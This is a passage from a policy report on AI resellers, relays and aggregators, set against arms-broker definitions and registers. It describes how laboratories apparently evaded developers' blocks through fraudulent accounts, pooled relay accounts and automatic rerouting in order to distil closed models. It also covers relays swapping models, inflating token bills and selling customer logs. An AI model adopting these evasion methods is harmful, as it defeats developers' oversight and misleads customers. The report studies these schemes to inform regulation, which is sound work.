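A rule requiring intermediaries to keep records would face the same difficulties, because the relay itself records the model's name and the number of tokens. If it has swapped the model, its records will be wrong about which technology the customer used. If it inflates the token count, a legal threshold based on usage could apply to customers who never reached it. On short requests like the one above, the count would be over a hundred times too high.

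Relays may have just as little information about who their customers are. Okta, a company that sells login security, found that many sellers ask for no personal information when a customer opens an account. The developer has reliable records of which model ran and how many tokens it processed, but sees only the accounts in the relay's pool. To link a person to the use of a model, an investigator would need both sets of records, and the relay's could be lost if the business disappeared, as four of the 17 services did.

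Wu and colleagues say a trustworthy record would contain the model and permissions the customer requested, anything the relay added, the tool calls returned and the tokens billed in each category. Developers could digitally sign some of these fields so that a relay could not alter them unnoticed. A signature protects only the fields it covers, so a signed answer does not prove that the bill is right. The record also requires the developer's cooperation, which a developer has no reason to give to an unauthorised relay.

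Relays do hold large logs of the full text their customers send and receive. Qian reports claims from Chinese programmers that relays make their real profit by selling these logs, but could not verify the claims. Jiang's *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security raised similar concerns in June 2026, warning developers about privacy breaches and illicit data trading. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interprets the warning as a sign that Beijing is widening its scrutiny from AI developers to the firms that connect users to their models.

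### Aggregators with permission

Lawful aggregators spare programmers a dozen separate accounts, put the charges on one bill, and let employers set limits for each employee. The pseudonymous blogger gogoduck912 puts OpenRouter's annual revenue at $50 million in early 2026, five times the figure for the previous October. The blogger also reports that SiliconFlow, a large Chinese aggregator that complies with Chinese rules, claims six million registered users. Large cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's.

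Zhang and colleagues needed a test to separate documented channels from what they call "shadow APIs". They counted a service as a documented channel if it disclosed where it sends requests, and they expected it to have a verifiable company, published terms and a privacy policy, ordinary company invoices, and sales only in regions that the developer allows. OpenRouter passed because it discloses its routing, so they left it out of the study. This test is better than one based on price or software. An outsider can apply most of it, but not the regional requirement, because a firm's promise to serve only permitted regions reveals little about how it finds out where a customer is or who owns it.

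How much the developer learns about the customer depends on whose account is used for the request. Some services let customers connect their own account with the developer, which can then identify them as it would any direct customer. If the aggregator uses its own account, the developer sees the aggregator, the content of the requests and any customer details that their contract requires the aggregator to pass on. These contracts are rarely public. An aggregator that uses its own account is the only party able to check the customer. It has a strong reason to do so properly, because a developer that lost confidence in it could close the account, and the aggregator would then lose that developer's models.

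### The distillation campaigns

The most serious accusation against these channels concerns distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence was IP addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies, and it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax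 moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

According to Anthropic, the laboratories obtained access through commercial services that resell Claude. One of these ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, about "industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. Qian objects that both Anthropic and the memorandum describe relays as though the laboratories had designed them, when most customers are programmers looking for cheap or otherwise unavailable models. The two views are compatible, because a relay that serves thousands of programmers also lets a laboratory hide its requests among theirs.

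Anthropic's accusations in September were much larger. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs* (2026) counts seven laboratories in it. Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic details cyber-espionage campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek") gives a total of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, with Alibaba accounting for 151 million between May and July 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* adds that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. A programmer running several coding assistants might also reach the resulting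 average of roughly 850 a day per account, so Anthropic has to look for patterns across accounts. Alibaba is also the parent of Apex, the company with the largest deals in Megaspeed's records, so the group is accused of using one kind of intermediary to reach models while it rented chips from another.

ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that laboratories used fraudulent accounts and bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. This partly supports the programmers' claims about relay logs, though it does not show how common such sales are. The article also reports that laboratories rerouted their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. A company that does this is itself acting as a relay, and its customers may believe they are using a Chinese model.

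### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

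According to the advisory, the companies use the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, aggregators and transfer stations, and switch routes automatically when a developer blocks them. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of programmers. The agencies object to aggregators because they "automatically obfuscate user metadata". That wording is harsh on lawful firms, because an aggregator that sends requests through its own account routinely hides its customers' details, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The agencies also treat aggregators as possible allies, recommending that developers, cloud platforms and aggregators share information to uncover campaigns spread across several of them.

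The agencies also advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Altering answers could harm a relay's ordinary customers, because their requests reach the developer through the same pool of accounts as the laboratory's. It would also complicate tests like those of Wu and colleagues, because a relay that forwarded answers faithfully could fail the comparison with the official API if the developer had degraded them.

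Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download from OpenAI without a relay. These problems make the lists an unreliable guide to which model contributed to which, but they don't undermine the main accusation, which agrees in outline with Anthropic's separate findings.

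### How much distillation explains

China's embassy in the United States called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to a PC Gamer headline. The accused companies could also defend themselves by pointing to distillation's ordinary uses, and Fortune (2026) questioned where standard industry practice ends.

American accounts differ on how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. The three agencies make the strongest claim, calling it the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. Anthropic more cautiously attributes the laboratories' progress "in significant part" to American models. Just Security, an online forum on security law, argues only that China's gains in efficiency did not rest on engineering alone. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese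 AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole.

Developers first train a large model on trillions of tokens, so the billions bought through relays cannot replace that stage. They matter more in the later stage, when a model learns to reason, write code and use tools from far fewer examples. Anthropic reports that the laboratories were after these abilities. Distillation also does little to replace chips, since a laboratory still needs them to train on the answers it collects. Anthropic argues that distillation therefore strengthens the case for export controls. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed the April memorandum, expects companies that rely on distillation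 to struggle as developers get better at detecting it.

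## Defining who counts as an intermediary

A law aimed at resellers, marketplaces and relays needs a definition that separates them from ordinary companies that also pass on computing power or AI models. Arms law similarly had to separate brokers from others who help sell weapons. The United States wrote its definition of a broker in 1997 and rewrote it in 2013 after a long argument with the arms industry over how many businesses it would cover.

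### The American definition of a broker

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for the arms trade, define "broker" in section 129.2. A broker is anyone who engages in the business of brokering and is American, located in the United States, or a foreign firm that Americans own or control.

The State Department's current *Registration and Licensing of Brokers* defines brokering as any action "on behalf of another" to facilitate the manufacture, export, permanent import or transfer of an American or foreign weapon or military service. Its examples include financing, insuring and transporting arms, as well as soliciting, negotiating or "otherwise assisting" in a sale, loan or lease. Acts not listed can also count as brokering.

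Under ITAR, a single occasion is enough to count as "the business of brokering," though the phrase suggests a regular trade. LexBlog's *ITAR Brokering* (2026) stresses that there is no minimum volume and that the rules can apply to a company that never touches a weapon.

The regulation then excludes regular employees acting for their employer and US government employees on official business. It also excludes Americans who arrange sales wholly inside the United States, companies acting for an affiliate under the same control, and end-users of weapons exported under licence. It does not cover people who supply only administrative services, such as office space, translation or advertising, or lawyers who only give legal advice. The exclusion for employees does not apply when the weapons come from or go to an embargoed country, so a salaried salesman in Virginia who arranges an arms shipment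 to China is personally a broker.

During the 2013 revision, one commenter asked the State Department for a complete list of brokering activities, and the department replied that this was not practical. Anyone unsure whether an activity counts as brokering can write to the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), the State Department office that registers arms brokers. The procedure is in section 129.9 of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

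### What the 2013 revision changed

Before the revision, the State Department (2012) defined a broker as someone who "acts as an agent for others" in arranging arms deals for a fee, commission or other consideration. The regulation's next paragraph was much looser and counted any action that facilitated the manufacture, export or import of arms as brokering. Export Law Blog observed that this wording arguably made every export lawyer a broker. Lawyers did not register, and DDTC did not press them to.

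In December 2011 the State Department proposed to remove the mismatch by deleting the narrower part, the phrase about agents. It noted in its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) that the phrase did not appear in the description of brokering activities that Congress had written into law in 1996. Without the phrase, anyone who facilitated an arms export would have been a broker unless an exemption applied.

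Of the 31 parties that commented, 27 objected to the scope. In their letters, collected in the State Department's *Brokering Comments*, they explained why they expected a large number of registrants. Huntington Ingalls, an American shipbuilder, calculated that the rule would make every exporter under the ITAR a broker and leave out only manufacturers that never export. The National Association of Manufacturers thought the rule could cover an airline that flew someone to a sales meeting or a hotel that hosted a marketing event. ADS, the British trade body that owns the Farnborough air show, feared that the rule would cover its own exhibition. A US official had said at a conference that he would not treat an air-show organiser as a broker, and ADS asked the department to put that in the regulation.

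Some of these fears were exaggerated. The proposal already excluded hospitality, including the hotel, and a worked example exempted a European manufacturer that sold weapons containing American parts. But a business that relies on an exemption has to be sure that it qualifies, and the letters gave good reasons for doubt. The Export Group for Aerospace and Defence (EGAD), which represents British exporters, made the best argument against the proposal itself. It objected that the department had treated "facilitation" as a synonym for brokering, although the word does not imply acting as a middleman.

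The department largely gave way. The final text requires action on behalf of another, which restores most of the old test. Pillsbury's *State Department Publishes Interim Final Rule* notes that this relieved businesses that buy and sell on their own account. However, the revision dropped the fee requirement, so an unpaid go-between now counts.

The State Department (2013) expected the register to shrink. It estimated that about 1,300 registered brokers would no longer need to be on it, and that another 300 could combine their entry with the one they held as manufacturers or exporters. All of the 1,300 were foreign, so the expected reduction came mainly from clearer limits on which foreigners the rule covers. The dispute over "facilitation" determined which kinds of work counted, but had much less effect on the expected numbers.

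### Carriers, banks and dealers

Shipping companies and banks help with nearly every arms deal, and they usually know little about it. U.S. rules count transport and finance as brokering but exempt firms that do nothing else from registering. Several commenters found this perverse. The Defense MOU Attaché Group, which represents 21 countries that trade arms with the United States, asked why the State Department did not write a narrower definition instead.

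US arms brokering rules count some firms as brokers but exempt them from registering, so that other restrictions still apply to them. Any broker, registered or not, needs approval from the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls to take part in a deal with an embargoed country. An American freight forwarder can therefore ship licensed rifles to Norway without registering, but it needs approval before it handles a cargo for a country under embargo. If the definition of a broker left out freight forwarders, the brokering rules would not apply to that cargo.

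A bank loses its exemption when it arranges deals. The 2011 proposal gave the example of a Caribbean bank that offers letters of credit to an American manufacturer and, to win the business, introduces it to an official who buys weapons for an Asian government. The introduction makes the bank a broker that must register. A bank that holds legal title to the weapons also loses the exemption, even if it never possesses them.

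Dealers who take title are harder to classify. A dealer who buys arms with his own money and resells them at his own risk is, on an ordinary reading, not acting for anyone else. This matters little for weapons leaving the United States, whose exporter needs a licence anyway, but more when an American dealer buys weapons in one foreign country and sells them in another. Shimon Yelinek, the broker in the *Otterloo* case, bought the Nicaraguan rifles himself, and a seller in his position who was subject to American law could argue that he was trading on his own account. A prosecutor would try to show that he had bought them for the Colombian group that received them.

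### Definitions in Europe and the Arms Trade Treaty

The European Union's 2003 common position on arms brokering covers people who negotiate or arrange transfers between two countries outside the EU, and dealers who buy and sell arms they own between such countries. In other ways it is narrower than the American definition, because it does not mention finance or transport and lets each member state decide whether to include exports from the EU itself.

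Britain introduced controls on brokers in May 2004 and, in the industry's view, went too far. EGAD's letter quotes an observer who said the government had wanted a precision-guided munition against brokers and had produced "the legislative equivalent of carpet bombing". ADS still thought the American proposal of 2011 defined brokers much more broadly than any definition in Britain or the EU.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 does not define brokering. Article 10 requires each member state to regulate brokering within its jurisdiction, and lists registration and written authorisation as possible ways to do so. One state can therefore comply with a definition that covers only paid agents, while its neighbour also covers dealers and shipping companies. Diplomats negotiating an agreement on AI intermediaries could also leave the term undefined, and would probably get more signatures, but a dealer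 could then move to a member state whose definition did not cover dealers.

### Testing the five kinds of AI intermediary

None of the five kinds of AI intermediary is an arms broker today, because neither computing time nor access to a model is on the US Munitions List. The current regulation also excludes most brokering of goods under the Commerce Department's export rules, such as AI chips. Helping to export these goods from the United States is never brokering, and helping to transfer them abroad is not brokering if Commerce has authorised the transfer. Neither exclusion was in the 2013 text.

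The definition is still useful as a test. Suppose its reference to weapons covered computing power from export-controlled chips and access to closed models, and every seller had the necessary American link, which many relay operators in China lack. All five kinds would then be facilitating a supply, so for most of them, whether they met the definition would depend on whether they act for somebody else.

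| Intermediary | Acting for another? | Result under the US wording |
|---|---|---|
| Compute reseller | Normally no, since it sells at its own price and risk | Not a broker, unless it buys to a customer's order |
| Compute marketplace | Yes, for the owners of the chips | Broker |
| API aggregator | Yes if customers connect their own accounts, usually no if it uses its own | Depends on whose account carries the request |
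| Relay service | Normally no, since it sells from accounts it controls | Not a broker |
| Agent | Yes, for the relay or data centre that pays the commission | Broker from the first introduction |

It can be unclear whether a reseller counts as a broker, as the Megaspeed case shows. Megaspeed would be a broker if it was buying machines on behalf of Apex, whose deposit roughly matched their price, but not if it was building up its own stock and Apex was just a customer willing to pay early.

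The exclusion for affiliates is a bigger problem. Spring belongs to ByteDance, so it would not be a broker even if all it did was pass capacity to its parent. The exclusion would also cover the $300 million of contracts between Megaspeed's subsidiaries. It makes sense in the arms trade, where the department did not want a manufacturer's sales office to have to register as a broker for its own factory. In the AI trade, however, the parent is often the restricted user, which export law bars from buying the chips itself.

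A marketplace could try to claim the exclusion for administrative services, which lists advertising. A site that only carried listings might qualify, but a platform that matches owners with customers and collects the money is arranging the lease. The platform could avoid coverage more easily by changing its contracts to rent each chip from the owner and relet it to the customer, which would make it a reseller even though its website looked the same.

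Agents could do the same by prepaying a relay and selling from the balance, as many in China already do. They would then be dealers trading on their own account, and a relay could protect its sales force by requiring every agent to prepay. But because the 2013 revision dropped the fee requirement, the wording would cover a student who set up a Claude account for a friend at the friend's request and charged nothing.

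If copied unchanged, the American definition would cover the people who make introductions but miss most of the firms that deliver the access. The European wording on dealers would not work either, because it covers goods that the dealer owns, and neither a compute reseller nor a relay owns the chips or the model. A definition for AI would have to name resale separately and refer to people who buy, rent or otherwise obtain access to supply it to others.

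### Defining by function, volume or controlled item

A functional definition would cover anyone who arranges or resells access to someone else's computing power or models. It would include all five kinds of intermediary, whatever the terms of their contracts. It would also include a consultant who opens cloud accounts for clients and a software firm that builds a model into its product. For example, a firm whose accounting program sends a customer's question to GPT and displays the answer is reselling access to GPT, in a small way, as part of the subscription.

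EGAD made the same complaint about weapons with American parts. It wrote that almost every foreign defence company uses such parts, so almost all would have to register as brokers. The final American text excludes a company that receives arms under a licence and later re-exports them with approval. A similar exclusion for AI could cover a firm that uses a model in its own product with the developer's permission.

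It is hard to decide when the product is more than a wrapper around the model. One test is whether customers can send the model any request they like. The accounting program would count as an ordinary product if it answered only questions about accounts. A general coding assistant would be harder to classify, because it accepts almost anything a programmer types. The exclusion would also need to end if a firm knew that a relay was using its chatbot to reach the model and let this continue.

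Defining intermediaries by volume exempts small sellers. The BIS rule of November 2026 applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing capacity, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A B200 chip has a TPP of about 36,000, so the threshold is roughly 330 of these chips. Spring leased seven times as many. According to Morrison Foerster, the count includes capacity in several data centres if they are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule simply by dividing a customer's machines between two buildings.

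This approach does not distinguish owners from middlemen. It applies to chips going to an owner like Nscale and to chips going to a firm that rents all the capacity it sells. It would also cover a data centre doing routine work for a large Chinese bank, because the exemption for commercial recommender systems does not cover all ordinary business. A marketplace of small owners would usually stay below the threshold, and an agent has no volume of its own to measure.

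A volume threshold is a poor way to identify intermediaries that resell access to models. A popular program with a built-in model may process more tokens than most relays, so a threshold low enough to cover those relays would also cover the software firm. Relays' own token counts are unreliable too.

The remaining option is to define intermediaries by the controlled item they deal in, as arms law does with its munitions list. BIS already has such a list for chips, and Morrison Foerster explain that the November rule still applies to an American chip after a manufacturer has built it into a foreign-made server. A definition covering everyone who supplies access to a machine with a listed chip would be simple to apply, but it would also cover an animation studio that rents out spare time on its servers and any software firm that runs its product on such machines.

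No such list exists for models now that BIS has removed its category for model weights. A government would have to list access to particular models and update the list as developers release new ones. Whether the software firm counted as an intermediary would then depend on which model it had chosen that month. A relay could also argue that it had not supplied a listed model, and it might be right, since some relays appear to substitute other models. The arms definition avoids this problem because it treats soliciting or promoting a sale as brokering in itself. An AI definition that included those words would still cover a seller who offered Claude and delivered a cheap substitute.

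### Foreign resellers in the 2024 cloud proposal

The United States also drafted a definition of one kind of AI intermediary in January 2024, when it proposed identity checks for cloud companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) defines a foreign reseller as a foreign person who opens an account for infrastructure as a service to supply that service, wholly or partly, to a third party. Infrastructure as a service means rented computing resources on which customers can run software they choose.

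This definition covers anyone who has an account and intends to resell from it, whether or not they act for somebody else, charge a fee or handle a minimum volume. It therefore includes dealers, whom the arms definition tends to leave out, but not pure agents or marketplaces that only introduce buyers to sellers, because neither needs an account. The proposal treats American resellers as cloud providers, with the same duties as the company they buy from.

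It is unclear whether the BIS definition of infrastructure services covers relays. A person who sends questions to Claude does not install software on Anthropic's machines, which suggests that reselling Claude is not reselling infrastructure. But BIS also wrote that the definition includes every service in which the customer contracts with a third party for access to hardware the customer does not control. Read literally, that would cover nearly all online software, including accounting programs. BIS named proxy services as an example, and a relay is technically a proxy because it forwards other people's requests. BIS asked for comments on which services belonged in the definition, after earlier commenters had disagreed about whether to include companies that offer only finished software.

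The proposal is also ambiguous about chains of resellers. In its introduction, BIS described a foreign reseller as someone with an account at an American provider. The formal definition mentions only an account for infrastructure as a service, without specifying the supplier. A Malaysian firm that rents from a Singaporean reseller of an American cloud, and then sublets, is only a customer under the first wording but also a reseller under the second. The wording could therefore decide whether the identity checks continue past the first reseller.

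Neither wording would have applied to Spring's or Apex's rentals, because the proposed duties begin with an American provider and neither company rented from one. BIS also stated that a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company would not count as an American provider, so an American cloud company could have served Spring or Apex through a Singapore subsidiary without the proposed rule applying to that subsidiary.

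## Registering intermediaries, and what registers achieved

A state that has defined brokers usually makes them register before they do business. The United States has kept a register of arms brokers since 1997, and its forms already require much of the information a regulator would want about an AI intermediary.

### The American register

Congress amended the Arms Export Control Act in 1996 to cover brokers, and the US State Department added detailed rules to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) the following year. A broker registers by filing a Statement of Registration with the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) and paying a fee. Under section 129.8 of the regulations, it must identify its owners and senior officers, and certify whether foreigners control it and whether any of its leaders has faced charges for certain crimes, including export offences.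 Normally the firm must register, but its individual employees need not. According to LexBlog, a manufacturer or exporter already registered with DDTC can usually add its brokering business to its existing registration.

A US arms broker's registration lasted five years in 2001, according to the State Department's *U.S. Brokering Laws and Enforcement* (2001). It now lasts one year, and the broker submits a report with each renewal. The report lists the past 12 months of brokering by type of weapon, quantity, dollar value and recipient, with the licence number or exemption the broker relied on. It also names everyone who took part and states what the broker earned or expects to earn. A broker who did no business must certify that. Brokers must also keep records, normally for five years after a licence or approval expires.

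Registration does not authorise any deal. Brokers need separate approval to arrange deals in most foreign weapons and listed types of American ones, and DDTC accepts requests only from registered brokers. A broker generally has to register even to use an exemption from approval. For example, an American who arranges a sale of foreign-made rifles to a NATO country may not need approval for the sale but still has to register.

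In April 2026 the US State Department's *60-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) estimated that brokers file 1,142 annual reports, each taking about two hours to prepare. The estimate was made to comply with a law on paperwork, but the number of registered brokers should be close to it because each must file a report. A second State Department notice with the same date and title estimated 170 requests a year for approval of deals, or about one for every seven reports. Most registered brokers therefore request no approval in a given year, either because their deals are exempt or because they have none, and the annual report is DDTC's main source of information about their brokering.

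The register was much smaller at first, with about 160 entries in June 2001. By 2013 it must have had at least 1,600, because the State Department expected that year's revision to remove or merge that many. It is hard to know how much of that growth came from new brokers and how much from existing brokers who discovered the rule. Two lawyers who advise defence companies, writing on LexBlog, still think the most common failure is that firms don't realise the rules apply to them.

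### Registration and licensing in other countries

Few countries rely on a register alone. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (Giezendanner, Mensah Sackey and colleagues, 2025), a review for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR and two partners, covers the reports that 70 members of the treaty had published by July 2024. Seventeen reported no measures for regulating brokers, though two of these ban brokering. The review identifies the approach taken by 48 states, including the two with bans.

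| Approach | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, then a licence for each deal | 26 | Estonia, Sweden |
| Licence only | 17 | Belgium, Norway |
| Registration only | 3 | Montenegro, Niger, Paraguay |
| Ban on brokering | 2 | Argentina, Palau |

Neither ban seems to result from a decision about brokers in particular. Argentina reported that its law does not define brokering and therefore does not permit it. Palau relies on a law that forbids anyone to have custody or control of firearms. The United States uses both a register and licences but is missing from the table because it never joined the treaty.

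Some states are hard to place in either of the first two rows. The reviewers count Britain among the 26 states that both register and license brokers, although British ministers have repeatedly refused to set up a register. Norway is in the licence-only group, but it automatically registers anyone who applies for a licence, as UNIDIR's *Developing a Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Brokering in Small Arms* (2006) explains. In 2004 the Small Arms Survey found registration in 21 of the 23 countries it compared, but in four of them, including Norway, the "register" was just a file of past licences, and in Germany and the Netherlands it covered only some kinds of trade. In the other 15, brokers in general had to register first.

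A file of past licences lists only people who have asked permission for a deal, while a true register also lists those who are looking for business or whose deals are exempt. In the United States, these additional people seem to be the majority.

The EU's common position of 2003 requires member states to license brokering between countries outside the EU. They may also set up a register and consider an applicant's past involvement in illicit trade, but registration can never replace the licence for a deal. Estonia and Germany reported that they use both a register and licences, while Belgium, Finland and Ireland use only licences.

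### The British argument

Britain considered a register for almost twenty years. In 1999, a minister told Parliament that the government had looked at the idea but preferred to control specific brokering activities (Hansard, 1999). Four years later, another minister said that licence applications would themselves create a database for enforcement (Hansard, 2003), which is essentially the Norwegian solution. A 2007 review concluded that a register would not justify the burden on business.

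Parliament's arms export committees repeatedly asked for a pre-licensing register of arms brokers. UK government papers from 2010 include their argument that officials needed "an additional element of vetting" before brokers applied for licences. In April 2014 the government asked for evidence on the costs and benefits. The UK government's *Pre-licensing register of arms brokers* (2014) records that the government received 78 responses, found no consensus, and decided in July 2015 to take no further action.

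In June 2016 Baroness Jolly brought a bill to the House of Lords that would have created a register of brokers. The best argument for it, made in a supporter's speech (Hansard, 2016), was that British officials examined the goods and the destination but did not have to check a broker's past convictions, pattern of deals, or use of companies in places like Gibraltar or the British Virgin Islands.

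The minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, opposed the bill, and it did not become law. Her speech, in Hansard's *Register of Arms Brokers Bill [HL] Debate* (2016), contains most of the likely objections to a register of AI intermediaries. She argued that brokers willing to trade without a licence would not bother to register, so the register would list only honest brokers. Prosecutors would need the same evidence against an unregistered broker as against an unlicensed one. A clean criminal record shows little about where the goods will go. The cost would fall on lawful firms, perhaps including insurers and shipping companies.

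She also dismissed the American register, saying it was "effectively in place of" detailed licensing. This was a mistake, because American brokers must register and then get approval for many of their deals. The other objections are more serious, and the record of existing registers gives some evidence on each.

### Information for the state

Registers have given governments information. DDTC uses the annual reports when it reviews licence applications and checks compliance, and it can share them with other agencies. When Estonia reported under the treaty, it had a public register, collected transaction reports from its brokers, and used the register to tell them about changed rules and prohibitions.

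The quality of the information is less certain. In December 2024 the Defense Trade Advisory Group, a panel of industry advisers to the State Department, said that the annual reports DDTC receives are often incomplete or inconsistent, and blamed vague rules about what to report. Its account is credible because its members represent the companies that write the reports, though they also have an interest in simpler rules.

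It is also hard to tell who is missing from a register. Swiss law requires foreigners who broker arms from Swiss territory to obtain a permit. Between 1998 and 2004 no foreign person or company applied for one, but Swiss officials told UNIDIR's researchers that such deals "probably took place" anyway. The example is a good one because the officials had no reason to make their own system look bad.

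Governments have also made little use of each other's lists. All but one of those that answered UNIDIR's questionnaire said they did not routinely share data on registered brokers and licence decisions with other countries, so a broker refused by one country could apply in another. Fewer than a third of the governments that received the questionnaire answered, so this finding is only indicative, but it fits treaty reports from nearly two decades later. Of the 59 states that reported measures to control brokers, 41 said they kept records of the authorisations they had granted, most for at least ten years. None mentioned keeping a record of brokers convicted by its courts. The Small Arms Survey had regarded such "institutional memory" as a main reason for having a register.

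### Screening out unfit applicants

A register lets officials refuse an applicant before there is any deal to examine. Switzerland asks for a copy of the applicant's criminal record and withdraws a permit that the broker hasn't used for three years. The Czech Republic could refuse a licence to an applicant who had broken trade laws at home or abroad. It also gave permits only to Czech companies with no more than 49 per cent foreign capital, whose directors were Czech citizens and permanent residents aged 21 or over.

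There is much less evidence on what these checks achieved. The Small Arms Survey and UNIDIR describe the rules but do not count the applicants who failed them. The other evidence is a handful of cases, and the best known is discouraging. Geza Mezosy, a Belgian of Hungarian origin, lost his Belgian arms dealing licence in 1993, which may have ended his business in Belgium. By the time a Belgian court sentenced him in his absence in 1996 for smuggling to and from Croatia and Bosnia, he had moved to South Africa. He went on brokering there until the police arrested him in 1998.

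Screening by criminal record would probably do even less for AI access, because a relay operator or a newly formed leasing company in Singapore usually has no record. Screening by ownership looks more useful. The restricted user in a large compute lease is often the parent of the company that signs, as with Spring and ByteDance or Apex and Alibaba, and the Czech rule shows that a state can make ownership a condition of entry. An American register would only need to make Chinese-owned firms declare their parent, not exclude them, since they do plenty of lawful business.

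### An offence that is simple to charge

The usual reply to Neville-Rolfe's first objection is that traffickers who stay off the register commit an offence by doing so. To prove unregistered brokering, a prosecutor has to show that the person brokered and was not registered, but does not have to show that the weapons were going to an embargoed country or that the broker knew it.

In August 2003 American authorities arrested Hemant Lakhani, a British citizen, for allegedly trying to sell a shoulder-launched missile for import into the United States, and the complaint accused him of brokering without having registered or obtained a licence. This was the only prosecution under the American brokering rules that the Small Arms Survey could find by 2004, seven years after the rules took effect. It found that convictions for brokering were also rare in other countries, where courts had more often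 convicted brokers of forgery, money laundering or breaking general export controls.

The Small Arms Survey offered several explanations for the small number of brokering prosecutions. American prosecutors told its researchers that many law enforcement officials had not heard of the brokering law and that agencies coordinated badly. Plea bargains may also have replaced some brokering charges with others, and most countries' laws were very new. The researchers measured effectiveness only by punishments and warned that they had few cases. A law can work without prosecutions if it persuades people to comply, and the growth of the American register from 160 entries to at least 1,600 suggests that it persuaded quite a few. Still, there is little evidence that registration makes prosecution easier. A criminal conviction under the American law also requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully,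 which is hard to show when even defence contractors overlook the rule.

Neville-Rolfe's argument about evidence was right for Britain. British law already required a licence for each deal, with up to ten years in prison for trading without one, so someone who brokered without registering would also have brokered without a licence. Making failure to register a second offence would have added little. It would add more in a country that doesn't require licences. When Thailand intercepted a plane carrying a large shipment of North Korean arms to Iran, New Zealand found that a company registered there had leased the plane. The New Zealand government (2017) explained that it could do nothing about the company because the country had no controls on brokering.

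The law on reselling access to closed models is in the same position as New Zealand's, since reselling Claude to an ordinary customer in China needs no export licence. A duty to register would make unregistered reselling itself an offence for the first time, whoever the customers were, so prosecutors would no longer have to rely on related crimes such as the use of stolen credit cards.

The first objection, that only honest firms register, largely applies to AI too. The closest test is China's filing requirement for AI services, which most relays ignore. An American register would be unlikely to get better compliance from the same sellers, because China has more power over a relay in Beijing than any foreign regulator would have. The register might do better with firms that need something from the United States, such as chips, a contract with a developer or an American bank account.

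### Diversion prevented

Nobody has shown how many weapons the registers kept out of the wrong hands. A deal that a broker abandons because of a register leaves no trace, and the Small Arms Survey did not try to measure this effect. Later research on diverted weapons shows how little a register can do after delivery.

Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons found in war zones, documented large quantities of small arms that brokers in the United States had supplied to security forces in Iraq or armed groups in Syria between 2014 and 2017, under American government contracts. Islamic State later obtained many of these weapons. Giezendanner and colleagues describe the brokers as registered, although this may only mean that they were incorporated in the United States. They add that in such cases there is often no evidence that the broker did anything wrong. The investigators usually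 conclude that the weapons leaked from stockpiles or that the forces lost them in battle, often years after the broker's work had ended.

A rifle that the investigators found in Afghanistan's Herat province in 2019 shows a more practical use for a register. It was one of 35,173 rifles that Hungary had supplied for the Afghan police in 2007 through an American broker, Sweet Analysis Services. Hungary answered the investigators' request promptly, but they could not reach the broker, which had filed for bankruptcy in 2013. Giezendanner and colleagues conclude that brokers should keep records that others can retrieve after the company has gone. A state that already holds copies of the annual reports does not depend on the broker to preserve those records.

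Zhang and colleagues found that some AI relays are also short-lived, so copies held by a regulator would be useful there too, but only for sellers who had filed.

### What an AI intermediary would file

BIS would be the most natural agency to run an American register of AI intermediaries, because it already controls chip exports. The table adapts the arms broker's registration form and annual report to the two kinds of sale and leaves out duties that only make sense for weapons.

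| Subject | Seller of computing power | Seller of model access |
|---|---|---|
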